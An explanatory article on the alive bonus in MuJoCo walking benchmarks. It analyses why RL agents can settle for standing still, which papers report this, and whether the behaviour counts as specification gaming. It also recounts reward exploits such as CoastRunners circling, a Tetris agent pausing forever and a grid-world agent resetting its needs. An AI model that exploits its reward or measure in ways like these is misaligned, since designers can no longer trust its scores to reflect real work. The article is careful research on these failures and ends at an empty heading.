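# Standing still for the alive bonus in MuJoCo walking tasks

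## What is the alive bonus, and why do walking tasks pay it?

Humanoid is a simulated task in which a learning program controls a human-shaped body and should make it walk forward as fast as possible. A program that only balances the body in place for a full attempt of 1,000 time steps earns about 5,000 points. Nearly all of those points come from the *alive bonus*, a fixed reward for every time step on which the body has not fallen. Two simpler tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, give a smaller bonus under the same kind of rule, and some learning programs have ended up standing still and collecting it.

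The three tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and became widely known through Gym, OpenAI's software library. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) presented the library as a common set of benchmarks for comparing algorithms, with a version number on each task to keep results comparable. The Farama Foundation now maintains the library as Gymnasium.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

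Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each time step the learning program, or *agent*, receives an observation and chooses an action. In Hopper the observation is eleven numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the velocities of these parts) and the action is three torques, one for each joint. The simulator then computes how the body moves and returns a new observation and a number called the *reward*.

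A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, so that the agent collects more reward. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the starting position until the agent falls or the time limit is reached. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

Many training algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is just below 1. The discounted return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, used γ = 0.99 for their walking tasks, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of an immediate one, but they scored the trained policies on the undiscounted sum. Returns below are undiscounted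 unless the text gives a discount factor.

### The bodies and the reward

Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot, moved by three motorised joints. Walker2d has a second leg and six motorised joints. Humanoid moves in three dimensions and has arms as well as legs, with 17 torques to set at every step.

The official task descriptions differ a little on the goal. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page asks for hops that move the body forward, and Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page asks for forward walking. Only Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page mentions speed: the body should walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Duan and colleagues, whose benchmark contained close relatives of all three bodies, gave one goal for every locomotion task, which was to move forward as quickly as possible. The reward in all three Gymnasium tasks fits that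 reading, since it grows in proportion to speed:

reward per step = alive bonus + forward reward − control cost

The forward reward is the body's average forward speed during the step, in metres per second, multiplied by a weight. It is negative when the body moves backwards. The control cost is another weight times the sum of the squared actions, so it penalizes large torques more. Humanoid also subtracts a contact cost, which grows with the square of the external forces on the body.

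These are the default values in the current version of each task, v5:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus per step | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Forward-reward weight | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Control-cost weight | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Contact-cost weight | none | none | 0.0000005 |
| Permitted torso height | above 0.7 m | 0.8 to 2.0 m | 1.0 to 2.0 m |
| Permitted torso angle | within 0.2 rad of upright | within 1 rad of upright | no limit |
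| Duration of a step | 0.008 s | 0.008 s | 0.015 s |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (15 s) |

The height and angle rows define what counts as "alive", which Gymnasium calls "healthy". Hopper also checks for extreme joint angles or velocities. A Hopper counts as fallen if it tips by more than about 11 degrees, whereas Walker2d can tip by up to about 57 degrees. Humanoid has no angle rule. Its torso starts at a height of 1.4 m, and any posture that keeps the centre of the torso between 1 and 2 m earns the full bonus, including a deep crouch.

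An episode can end in two ways. *Termination* happens when the body leaves its permitted range, after which the agent receives no further reward. A Humanoid that falls at step 200 loses the remaining 800 bonuses, worth 4,000 points. *Truncation*, Gymnasium's term for reaching the time limit, ends the episode after 1,000 steps whatever the body is doing and does not imply failure.

### What standing still earns

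A policy that balances until the time limit collects 1,000 bonuses, which total 1,000 points in Hopper and Walker2d and 5,000 in Humanoid. The control cost, a penalty for applying torque, would subtract at most 3 points per episode in Hopper, 6 in Walker2d and 272 in Humanoid. Those maximums assume full torque at every joint on every step, and quiet balancing should need far less. Humanoid also subtracts a contact cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses total about 100 points in Hopper and Walker2d and 500 in Humanoid, because the discounted sum of 1,000 equal rewards is close to 100 times one reward.

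In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht did this calculation for an earlier version of Humanoid with the same bonus. They got 5,000 minus a small penalty for the actions, and added that a body that topples forward at the very end of the episode scores above 5,000.

The Humanoid's forward reward matches its alive bonus of 5 per step at 4 metres per second (5 divided by 1.25), which is a run for a person. At a walking pace of 1 metre per second, the forward reward is 1.25 per step, so four fifths of the reward before costs still comes from the bonus for not having fallen. In Hopper and Walker2d, the two terms are equal at 1 metre per second.

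The total forward reward in an episode depends only on how far the body has travelled. Each metre is worth 125 points in Hopper and Walker2d and about 83 in Humanoid. The alive bonus for standing through a full episode equals the forward reward for travelling 8 metres in Hopper and Walker2d, and 60 metres in Humanoid.

This makes total scores hard to interpret. Researchers often report how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach some threshold, and Mania and colleagues objected to two thresholds then in use for Humanoid, 2,500 and 5,280. A body can reach the first by standing for half an episode. With the v5 weights, it can reach the second by standing for the whole episode and moving about three and a half metres. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, which with the same weights requires moving about 12 metres in 15 seconds. Hopper's official threshold of 3,800 is a better test of hopping,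 because a body that stays up for the whole episode must also average about 2.8 metres per second to reach it.

### Where the bonus came from

The alive bonus is older than Gym. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the training algorithm TRPO and tested it on a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker. The swimmer's reward was its forward speed minus a small penalty on effort. The hopper's reward was the same plus 1 for every step in a nonterminal state, and its episode ended when it fell. The caption to the learning curves notes that the hopper and walker could score −1 with no forward velocity, using a policy that had learned "balanced standing, but not walking". The minus sign makes sense if the curves show cost (negative reward) averaged per step. On that reading, the walker also received the bonus, although the paper lists it only for the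 hopper.

A few months later, an overlapping group moved to three dimensions in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). The reward for their humanoid biped was its forward speed, minus penalties on torque and impact, plus a constant of 0.2. For their four-legged body, the constant was 0.05.

Duan and colleagues kept much of this in their 2016 benchmark, rllab. Its Hopper received a reward of 1 per step for being "alive", its two humanoids 0.2 and its four-legged Ant 0.05. Its Walker received no bonus, even though its episodes ended when it fell, under almost the same height and angle limits as today's Walker2d.

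Gym made the bonus larger and more uniform. In the v1 tasks that Mania and colleagues used, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid all had an alive bonus, and the Humanoid's was 5, which is 25 times the constant in the earlier humanoid tasks. The comparison also depends on how heavily each task weights forward speed. With that weight included, the bonus equals the forward-speed term at 0.2 metres per second for the 2015 biped and at 4 metres per second for the current Humanoid. The 1,000-step limit also dates from v1, according to the Farama Foundation's version history.

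The name of this constant has changed over time. Older Gym documentation uses "alive bonus", Mania and colleagues wrote "survival bonus", and the v5 setting is `healthy_reward`.

### What the bonus is for

Schulman and colleagues, who trained the 2015 biped, wrote that the constant alive bonus encourages longer episodes, and that without it the penalty terms might produce a policy that ends the episode as quickly as possible.

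Early in training the body does not yet move forward, so the forward reward is near zero while the penalties for torques and impacts already apply. Each step then has a small negative reward, and since a fall ends the episode, the agent gets the highest return by falling at once. A constant alive bonus larger than the penalties makes each step's reward positive, so staying up becomes better than falling.

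This explanation mostly matches which tasks have a bonus. In rllab, the Swimmer and the Half-Cheetah have no termination rule, so an agent cannot avoid the penalties by ending the run early, and neither task gives a bonus. The 2015 biped had a second task, getting up from the floor, where the fall rule did not apply and the reward contained no constant.

Rllab's Walker is the exception because it has a fall rule but no bonus. When Duan and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-training algorithms, the policies tended to jump forward for a quick gain and fall over instead of walking steadily. This is roughly what a designer might worry about without a bonus, but it is weak evidence that the bonus was needed. TRPO got more than twice REINFORCE's average return on Walker with the same reward. The same researchers also warned that Hopper, which did have the bonus, could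 get stuck diving forward too.

The stated purpose explains why there is a bonus much better than it explains the bonus's current size. In the v5 Humanoid, the control cost cannot exceed 0.272 per step, so a bonus of 5 is at least 18 times what is needed to cover it. In Hopper, the bonus is over 300 times what is needed. Some margin is sensible because the Humanoid is also penalized for contact forces and any body loses reward when it stumbles backwards, but these considerations seem unlikely to explain a figure like 5.

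Mania and colleagues suggested instead that the bonus was probably there to help train *stochastic* policies. A stochastic policy draws each action at random from a range that the policy sets, while a *deterministic* one always gives the same action for the same observation. Random torques keep the body moving even when movement earns no reward. The agent first struggles to stay upright, and the bonus helps it learn to do so, while the random movement produces accidental steps from which it can learn to walk. Mania and colleagues trained deterministic policies, which lack this source of movement, and found the bonus a hindrance (the next section explains why).

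The bonus can also be seen more simply as part of the task. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a study of Hopper as a benchmark, gives the goal as hopping forward without falling over, and the alive bonus rewards not falling over. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes Hopper's forward reward as the primary objective and the bonus as a "survival incentive". It also calls the bonus small, but the bonus is large compared with the control cost, and the forward reward exceeds the bonus only when Hopper moves faster than 1 metre per second.

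### The tasks today

The MuJoCo walking tasks are still active benchmarks. Farama Foundation developers released v5 of the tasks with Gymnasium 1.0.0. Among other fixes, a robot no longer receives the bonus when its body is outside the permitted range. The default bonus for Humanoid is still 5. The developers say that hundreds of papers, if not thousands, have used the MuJoCo tasks. They also acknowledge that the robot models date from around 2012 and don't resemble real machines, and that good current algorithms can solve even the hardest tasks.

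## Why does an agent settle for standing still?

An agent can earn much more by walking well than by standing still, even with the alive bonus. Hopper's official reward threshold is nearly four times what standing earns. In Humanoid, Mania and colleagues trained policies that averaged more than 11,500 under the default reward, compared with about 5,000 for standing.

Standing still is likely a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would score higher. Training usually improves a policy through many small changes, so it can get stuck there. In the walking tasks, this happens because the agent receives a constant reward at every step until it falls.

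### Why the fall rule matters

If every episode lasted exactly T steps, adding a constant b to the reward at each step would raise every policy's undiscounted return by bT and its discounted return by b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Neither increase would depend on whether the agent walked, stood or lay on the floor, so the ranking of policies would not change.

In the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of benchmark tasks, a Hopper that has fallen over earns no reward, but the episode continues, according to *Can we hop in general?*. Because the episode continues, adding a constant to the reward at every step would not favour any policy over another.

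In the Gymnasium tasks, a body that falls after n steps collects only n bonuses, so the bonus favours policies with long episodes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a minimal example of this effect. The agent can alternate between two states until the time limit, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep alternating if every step gives a reward of +1, and move to the third state at once if every step gives −1.

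*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. An agent that stands still for the alive bonus shows survival bias.

### The bonus as a penalty for falling

With discounting, the alive bonus is equivalent to a fixed penalty for falling. To see this, ignore the time limit for now and consider a body that stays up for n steps and then falls. Its bonuses add up to

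b(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^n × b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second term is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for falling, discounted because the fall is n steps ahead. Replacing the bonus of b per upright step with a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for falling would therefore leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 100 points in Hopper and Walker2d, and 500 in Humanoid. For comparison, a Humanoid that walked at 1 metre per second and never fell would collect a discounted forward reward of only 125. (Before the v5 fix that the Farama Foundation lists, a fall still earned one last bonus, which made Hopper's penalty 99.)

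The same result follows from the theory of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policy is best. Here Φ(s) is a number assigned to each state, called its potential. Other additions can change the best policy, and ruling that out requires knowing more about the task.

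*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, for episodes that end, the guarantee holds only if the final state has a potential of zero. De Asis, Elsayed and He used this condition in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (2026) to work out the effect of adding a constant to the reward. They set the potential to b/(1 − γ) in every state except the final one. The added reward is then −b on an ordinary step and −b/(1 − γ) on the step that ends the episode. A designer can therefore remove a bonus of b without changing the ranking of policies, but only if a fall subtracts b/(1 − γ) from the reward.

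De Asis and colleagues also point out that ending an episode is equivalent to entering a state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward at every step. The higher the reward elsewhere, the worse it is to enter that state.

Ignoring the time limit makes little difference at γ = 0.99, because at the start of an episode a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01% of an immediate one. Many algorithms also ignore the limit by design. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates the discounted return from each state, by *bootstrapping*, which means moving each estimate towards the current reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After a fall, the algorithm sets the next state's value to zero. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard practice at the time limit, which is to use the next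 state's estimate as if the episode were continuing.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this distinction on Hopper and Walker2d with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, but test episodes could last up to a million. PPO did significantly better when it bootstrapped at the time limit.

### How well must an agent move to beat standing?

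The following calculation is a simplification and does not come from the cited papers. Suppose a moving agent earns g per step in forward reward minus costs, and falls after n steps. A standing agent earns nothing but the bonus, and lasts until the time limit T. The moving agent gets the higher return only if

g > b × [(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ^n) − 1]

Without discounting, the condition simplifies to g > b(T/n − 1). The table below gives the required speed in metres per second, with T = 1,000 and costs ignored. Walker2d has the same values as Hopper.

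| Fall after | Hopper, undiscounted | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Humanoid, undiscounted | Humanoid, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 19 | 1.5 | 76 | 6.1 |
| 100 steps | 9 | 0.58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 200 steps | 4 | 0.15 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 500 steps | 1 | 0.007 | 4 | 0.03 |

Without discounting, a Humanoid that falls after 200 steps (3 seconds) must move at 16 metres per second to earn more reward than standing still, which is faster than any human sprinter. With γ = 0.99, a slow walk of about 0.6 metres per second is enough, because the bonuses it would have collected much later count for little. Discounting helps less when the fall comes very early, and a Humanoid that falls after 50 steps still needs about 6 metres per second.

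Humanoid's thresholds are four times Hopper's because its bonus is five times as large and its forward-reward weight is only 1.25 times as large.

The calculation can also give the number of steps that a body moving at a certain speed must stay up to earn more than it would by standing still. A Humanoid walking at 1 metre per second must stay up for more than 800 steps without discounting, but only about 160 with γ = 0.99. A Hopper moving at 2.8 metres per second, the average speed implied by its official threshold, needs about 263 steps without discounting and 31 with γ = 0.99.

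The model assumes full speed from the first step, which favors moving, but it also assumes that the agent will certainly fall, which favors standing still. If the agent never falls, moving earns more than standing at any forward speed whose reward exceeds the extra penalties for moving.

With no bonus, the threshold is zero, so any forward movement beats standing, no matter how soon the agent falls. This fits the opposite failure, in which agents learn to dive forward.

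### How training gets there

An untrained agent soon falls. In Humanoid, staying up for ten more steps adds 50 points to the undiscounted return, as much as moving 60 centimetres further forward. Small improvements in balance therefore raise the return immediately, while trying to move faster raises it only if the extra distance is worth more than any steps lost to an earlier fall. In Hopper, ten more steps are worth only 8 centimetres, so the gains from moving forward can match those from better balance much earlier in training.

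Once an agent can balance for all 1,000 steps, it collects every available bonus, and only forward movement can add much to its score. But trying to walk risks a fall, which would forfeit the remaining bonuses. A Humanoid that starts to walk and falls at step 900 loses 500 points and must have travelled 6 metres to make up for them.

A small change to a standing policy is more likely to add some risk of falling than to cause a fall at a fixed time. Suppose a change adds forward reward g per step but also a probability p of falling at each step. With discounting and no time limit, the change pays off only if

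g > p × b/(1 − γ)

Moving forward beats standing still only if the extra reward per step exceeds the chance of a fall on that step times the reward lost by falling. Shuffling forward at 0.1 metres per second earns a Humanoid an extra 0.125 per step. At γ = 0.99, the shuffle is better only if the body falls less than once in 4,000 steps. Without discounting, a fall at a random point in the episode loses about 2,500 points on average, so the limit is about one fall in 20,000 steps. The corresponding limits for Hopper are one fall in 1,000 steps with discounting and about one in 5,000 without.

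A first clumsy step is probably much riskier than standing still. If so, changes towards walking lower the score at first and are discarded in training before the agent learns to step safely.

This argument is about what is likely and doesn't prove that standing is a local optimum in the strict sense. A small change that made the body creep forward without added risk or penalty would improve the score, and whether one exists depends on the body and the policy network. Mania and colleagues called the standing policies they found "likely local optima".

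### Discounting and exploration

How an algorithm explores also affects whether the agent gets stuck standing still. Some algorithms change the policy's parameters and compare whole episodes. Others keep the policy fixed during an episode and add random noise to its actions.

Mania and colleagues used the parameter-changing approach in augmented random search, which creates pairs of policies by shifting the parameters slightly in opposite random directions. It runs both policies in a pair, compares their undiscounted returns, and moves the parameters towards the better one, giving larger differences more weight. If one Humanoid of a pair stands for the whole episode and the other falls at step 200, the difference in their alive bonuses equals the reward for 48 metres of forward movement, so comparisons like this mostly teach the policy to avoid falling.

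They explained their standing policies in much the same way, saying that the bonus discourages policies that fall early, which the search has to try to discover walking. They solved the problem by subtracting the bonus during training. *ClipUp* (2020), which tested another method that changes parameters, reports the same problem and remedy. This is good evidence that the bonus caused the standing. The explanation about early falls is plausible but inferred.

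Algorithms that add noise to actions usually also discount future rewards, which, by the calculation above, should make it easier to leave a standing policy. They also receive more detailed feedback, because a critic can learn that a particular forward movement was good even if the body falls much later. A method that only compares total returns can't separate the effect of the movement from that of the fall.

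The noise may help by producing the accidental steps that Mania and colleagues had in mind. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used it to explain why DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic and adds noise to the actions of a deterministic policy, can fail to learn to move. They argued that in an unstable body like Hopper, the noise causes sudden falls. Because many attempts to explore end in failure, the critic has trouble learning how valuable movement is. Surviving to the time limit then becomes a local optimum, and they reported that DDPG settled there.

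These explanations are compatible, because a little noise may produce useful steps if the body can recover its balance but topple it otherwise. But the DDPG result shows that discounting and action noise together do not reliably prevent standing still.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker using TD3, a successor to DDPG, with a discount factor of 0.99. When they raised the alive bonus from 1 to 5, the walker learned to balance without stepping forward. That fits the calculation, since a bonus five times as large makes every threshold speed five times as high. They also found that training got stuck in standing more easily when the policy set target joint angles instead of torques, because a constant set of targets holds the body upright. So whether an agent settles for standing depends on how easily training finds a standing policy as well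 as on the reward for standing.

The evidence for the separate roles of discounting and exploration is weaker. The studies used algorithms that differed in both at once, and Reda and colleagues also used a different simulator, PyBullet. Their experiment isolates the effect of the bonus. The claim that discounting makes standing still less attractive rests on the arithmetic, and the claim that changing parameters makes standing still harder to escape rests on how the methods that do this work.

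### Does the constant also slow learning directly?

A constant reward can affect learning even where it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Reward Centering* (2024) studied tasks that never end and found that standard discounted methods performed much worse when the rewards were shifted by a constant. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) offers an explanation for algorithms that learn value estimates: shifting the reward is equivalent to starting from different estimates. A positive shift makes the agent more conservative, and a negative shift makes it explore more.

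The alive bonus shifts rewards upward. A new critic's value estimates typically start near zero, while an upright Humanoid's discounted bonuses are worth up to 500. As the critic learns this, its estimates for familiar upright states could rise above those for anything the agent has not tried. This would give the agent another reason to keep standing, besides the fall penalty.

An experiment by De Asis and colleagues gives some evidence against a large effect. They ran an algorithm that subtracts a learned constant from every reward and adjusts the final step so that the ranking of policies stays the same. This removes much of the constant offset but keeps the incentive not to fall. Over 30 runs per task, the change improved returns considerably in Ant and HalfCheetah, but in Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid they reported only that it did no worse than the original algorithm. If the offset were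 the main obstacle in those three tasks, removing it should have helped more. However, the experiment measured returns and did not count how many policies stood still.

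## Where has it been reported, and is it specification gaming?

Most published reports of standing policies are a sentence or two in papers about something else. Four papers from 2017 to 2022 describe the behaviour in the Gym tasks. Their descriptions of the movement match, but none gives the number of training runs that ended that way. Two other reports concern closely related tasks. The 2015 caption about balanced standing predates Gym, and Reda and colleagues used another simulator.

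### The four reports

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained DDPG and three other algorithms on Hopper-v1, five times each with different random seeds. They concluded from DDPG's learning curve that it had converged on surviving to the time limit, which is worth about 1,000 points.

The paper's results table supports this only in part. DDPG averaged 1,632 points on Hopper, with a 95% confidence interval from 607 to 2,370. If all five final policies had stood still, each would have scored within a few points of 1,000 and the interval would have been very narrow. The standard error for the same setting was 459, which implies that individual runs' scores had a standard deviation of about 1,000. Some runs must therefore have moved forward, and others probably fell early. The remark about standing may describe some of the runs, or a stage of training.

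Henderson and colleagues also tried two other implementations of DDPG, which averaged 593 and 749 points in the default setting. A Hopper that stands for a full episode cannot score that low unless it drifts backwards, by about two metres for a score of 749 and further for 593. Many of those policies had probably not learned to balance.

The following year, Mania and colleagues gave the clearest description. With the default reward, their augmented random search found policies that made the MuJoCo models stand still for a thousand time steps. The policies were linear, meaning that each torque was a weighted sum of the observed numbers. They attribute the problem to the survival bonus in general and don't give separate results for each body. They later used 100 random seeds per task, an unusually large number, but trained without the bonus, so those runs can't show how often the default reward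 leads to standing.

The 2020 paper *ClipUp* reports "the same issue" in Walker2d-v2 and Humanoid-v2. Like augmented random search, its training method changed the parameters of linear policies and compared whole episodes, but it replaced the returns with ranks. At a given rank, a policy counted the same whether it scored 10 or 4,000 points below another. The explanation in the previous section involves augmented random search, which gives more weight to large differences in return. If the runs that stood still also used ranks, as the reported runs did, the size of the penalty for an early fall is not essential, because policies that fall early only need to rank below policies that stand.

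The last of the four reports describes the problem in neural networks rather than linear policies. In *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) evolved networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. They report that the survival bonus in Humanoid-v2 encouraged policies that stood on one spot until the time limit. They cite Mania and colleagues in the same sentence, so it is hard to tell how much of the claim is based on their own runs.

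The three later groups all removed the bonus during training, which suggests that they took the problem seriously. But all three, including Mania and colleagues, published results only for the changed reward, with 30 runs per method and task in *ClipUp* and 20 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. These reports are good evidence that standing happens with methods that change parameters and compare whole episodes, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens. The only report on a different kind of method is about DDPG, and its scores are mixed.

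*Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, a post on the forum of the competition site AIcrowd, describes constant muscle activations that keep a body standing longer than usual. The body is a muscle-driven model in a simulator other than MuJoCo, and the poster found the activations by hand, tuning one of them by binary search. No agent learned to stand, so the post is not a case of the behaviour discussed here.

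### What scores can reveal

When a paper gives only the total reward, the alive bonus makes it hard to tell what the body did. Mania and colleagues rejected two Humanoid reward thresholds, 2,500 from a paper by Gu and colleagues and 5,280 from one by Rajeswaran and colleagues, and preferred 6,000. With the v5 reward weights and no costs, a Humanoid that stays up for the whole episode would score 5,280 by shuffling at about 0.2 metres per second and 6,000 by walking slowly at about 0.8.

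The number of episodes needed to reach 2,500 points measures how quickly an algorithm learns to balance, but the researchers wanted to compare how quickly algorithms learn to walk. The policies in those papers did not necessarily stand still, since an agent can pass 2,500 points early in training and later learn to walk well.

The alive bonus affected the thresholds for the other bodies much less. Mania and colleagues used 3,120 for Hopper and 4,390 for Walker2d, which require average speeds of about 2.1 and 3.4 metres per second over a full episode.

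Low scores are ambiguous too. A Hopper that runs at 3 metres per second and falls at step 250 collects 250 points in bonuses and 750 in forward reward. That total of 1,000 is the same as for standing still, but the Hopper has travelled 6 metres in 2 seconds. A Humanoid that moves at 2 metres per second and falls at step 667 travels 20 metres and scores about 5,000, again the same as for standing still.

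In a table that Mania and colleagues compiled for Walker2d after one million time steps, four algorithms scored close to what standing still earns. Augmented random search scored 894, and the other three scored between about 800 and 1,000. But augmented random search had trained without the bonus, so its training didn't reward standing, and its score more likely came from walking that ended in falls. The other three scores could come from standing, from falling, or from a mixture of runs.

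Reporting the average episode length would remove most of this ambiguity. Subtracting the bonus for each upright step from the return leaves the forward reward minus the penalties. A Hopper with a return of 1,000 and an episode length of 1,000 has hardly moved forward, whereas one with the same return and a length of 250 has earned 750 points by moving. According to the Farama Foundation, the v5 tasks also return each component of the reward separately, so researchers can record the forward reward directly.

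Henderson and colleagues recommended showing the trained behaviour as well as the returns. Their example was Swimmer, where an agent can score about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming properly. The learning curve rises and levels off as it would for a successful agent, so the difference is visible only in a video. Swimmer has no alive bonus, so tasks without one can also produce misleading scores.

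It is unclear how common standing still is today. The Farama Foundation credits TD3 and SAC with solving even the hardest tasks, which suggests that they don't usually end up standing still in Humanoid. But they could still get stuck in some runs, and the Foundation gives no failure rate. Its statement also doesn't cover random search and evolutionary methods, which account for three of the four reports.

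### Does it fit the definition?

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, so the alive bonus and the fall rule are both part of it.

Standing still is hard to classify as specification gaming because the behavior has to satisfy the stated objective. That objective is to get as much reward as possible, and a standing policy gets far less than a good walking policy. Standing still does resemble specification gaming in that the designer wanted the body to move forward, and the agent collects the reward for staying upright without moving.

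A boat-racing game shows the difference. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

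The boat's unintended circling earned more than finishing the race, so there was no reason to expect a better training algorithm to make it finish. But in Humanoid, standing still earns less than half as much as the best walking policies, so a better algorithm should produce walking instead.

### The case against the label

*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced a widely used list, restricts specification gaming to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Standing still is a suboptimal solution, so on this reading it does not belong on the list.

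Krakovna and colleagues also write that specification gaming results from a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". But in the walking tasks, the algorithm clearly matters. On the same Hopper-v1 task with the same bonus, Henderson and colleagues found that TRPO averaged 2,965 points and PPO 2,715, with confidence intervals well above 1,000. Mania and colleagues found linear policies that stood still and others that scored above 11,500, so the limits of the policy don't explain the problem either. A linear policy could have walked, but the search did not find one that did.

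Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so correct specifications become more important as algorithms improve. Standing still under the default reward should instead become less common, because better algorithms should be better at finding walking policies.

They add that specification gaming can be a good sign when the aim is only to test algorithms, since the agent has found a new way to achieve the given objective. Standing still scores low, so it is not a success even in that limited sense.

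### The case for the label

The reward still contributes to the problem. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus, which kept their search from settling on standing, and Reda and colleagues produced standing by raising it. A designer who watches a Humanoid balance for 15 seconds has good reason to say the reward favors the wrong behavior, even if a better policy exists.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. It formally defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return.

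By that test, the Hopper reward is hackable if the true reward is distance travelled. Suppose one policy runs at 3 metres per second and falls at step 200, scoring 800 points, ignoring costs, and travelling 4.8 metres. A second policy stands still for the whole episode and scores 1,000. Switching to the second policy raises the proxy return by 200 points but reduces the distance to zero. However, the policies with the highest proxy return still move forward, so fully optimizing this proxy would not produce standing.

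Whether standing still counts as specification gaming also depends on what the designer wants. If avoiding falls is part of the goal, as it is in some descriptions of Hopper, the designer might prefer a policy that stands still to one that runs for 1.6 seconds and falls. In that case, the example doesn't show a loss in true reward.

A stored copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has about 60 entries, none of which describes an agent standing still in Hopper, Walker2d or Humanoid. Its one MuJoCo walking task is Half Cheetah, where an algorithm exploited the reward for forward speed and caused a numerical overflow. But the list relies on submissions, so standing still may be missing only because nobody submitted it.

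Some entries also resemble standing still. One agent paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Another, playing Elevator Action, stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small amount of reward. An agent that played the rest of the game well could probably have scored more, which would make this a suboptimal solution too. The list therefore seems less strict than the 2018 post.

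The case for calling this specification gaming is strongest when the objective is a score threshold. If a researcher counts a Humanoid as successful once it reaches 2,500 points, a policy that reaches that score by standing still clearly "satisfies" the objective, as the definition by Krakovna and colleagues requires. When the objective is to maximize the return, standing is better described as a local optimum that the alive bonus helps to create. A better algorithm can fix that problem, but if standing is enough to meet a threshold, the only fix is to change the threshold.

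### A recent parallel

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a better-measured example of an agent that fails even though the reward favours the intended behaviour. Metoyer trained PPO on small grid-world puzzles. In the main puzzle, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received one reward for solving the puzzle and another for reducing three simulated "needs", which grew over time. Seeing a new view, picking up an object or opening a door reduced one of the needs. An extra action reset all three needs to zero, which also earned the second reward but did not help solve the puzzle.

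The second reward has a fixed limit. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs. The reward at each step is the value of D before the step minus its value afterwards. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the starting value minus the final value. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the agent can never get more than 0.75 in total from this reward.

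Solving the puzzle earns more than that. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found a solution with a total return above 0.75 for every one. The best solutions with the reset action used it once or twice and still reached the goal.

PPO nevertheless solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, it solved 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, PPO solved DoorKey in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 it solved only 3 of 20. Metoyer attributed the failure to the learner, since the best policy under this reward solves the task, but still called the behaviour wireheading, a term for an agent tampering with its own reward.

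As in the walking tasks, an easy source of reward kept the agent from learning the intended behaviour, which would have earned more. The paper also reports how many runs failed with and without the exploit, unlike the four reports on standing. However, the trained policies in the puzzles stayed close to random, while a standing Humanoid has learned to balance for 1,000 steps, so the two failures may have different causes in training.

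## Which changes make the agent walk?

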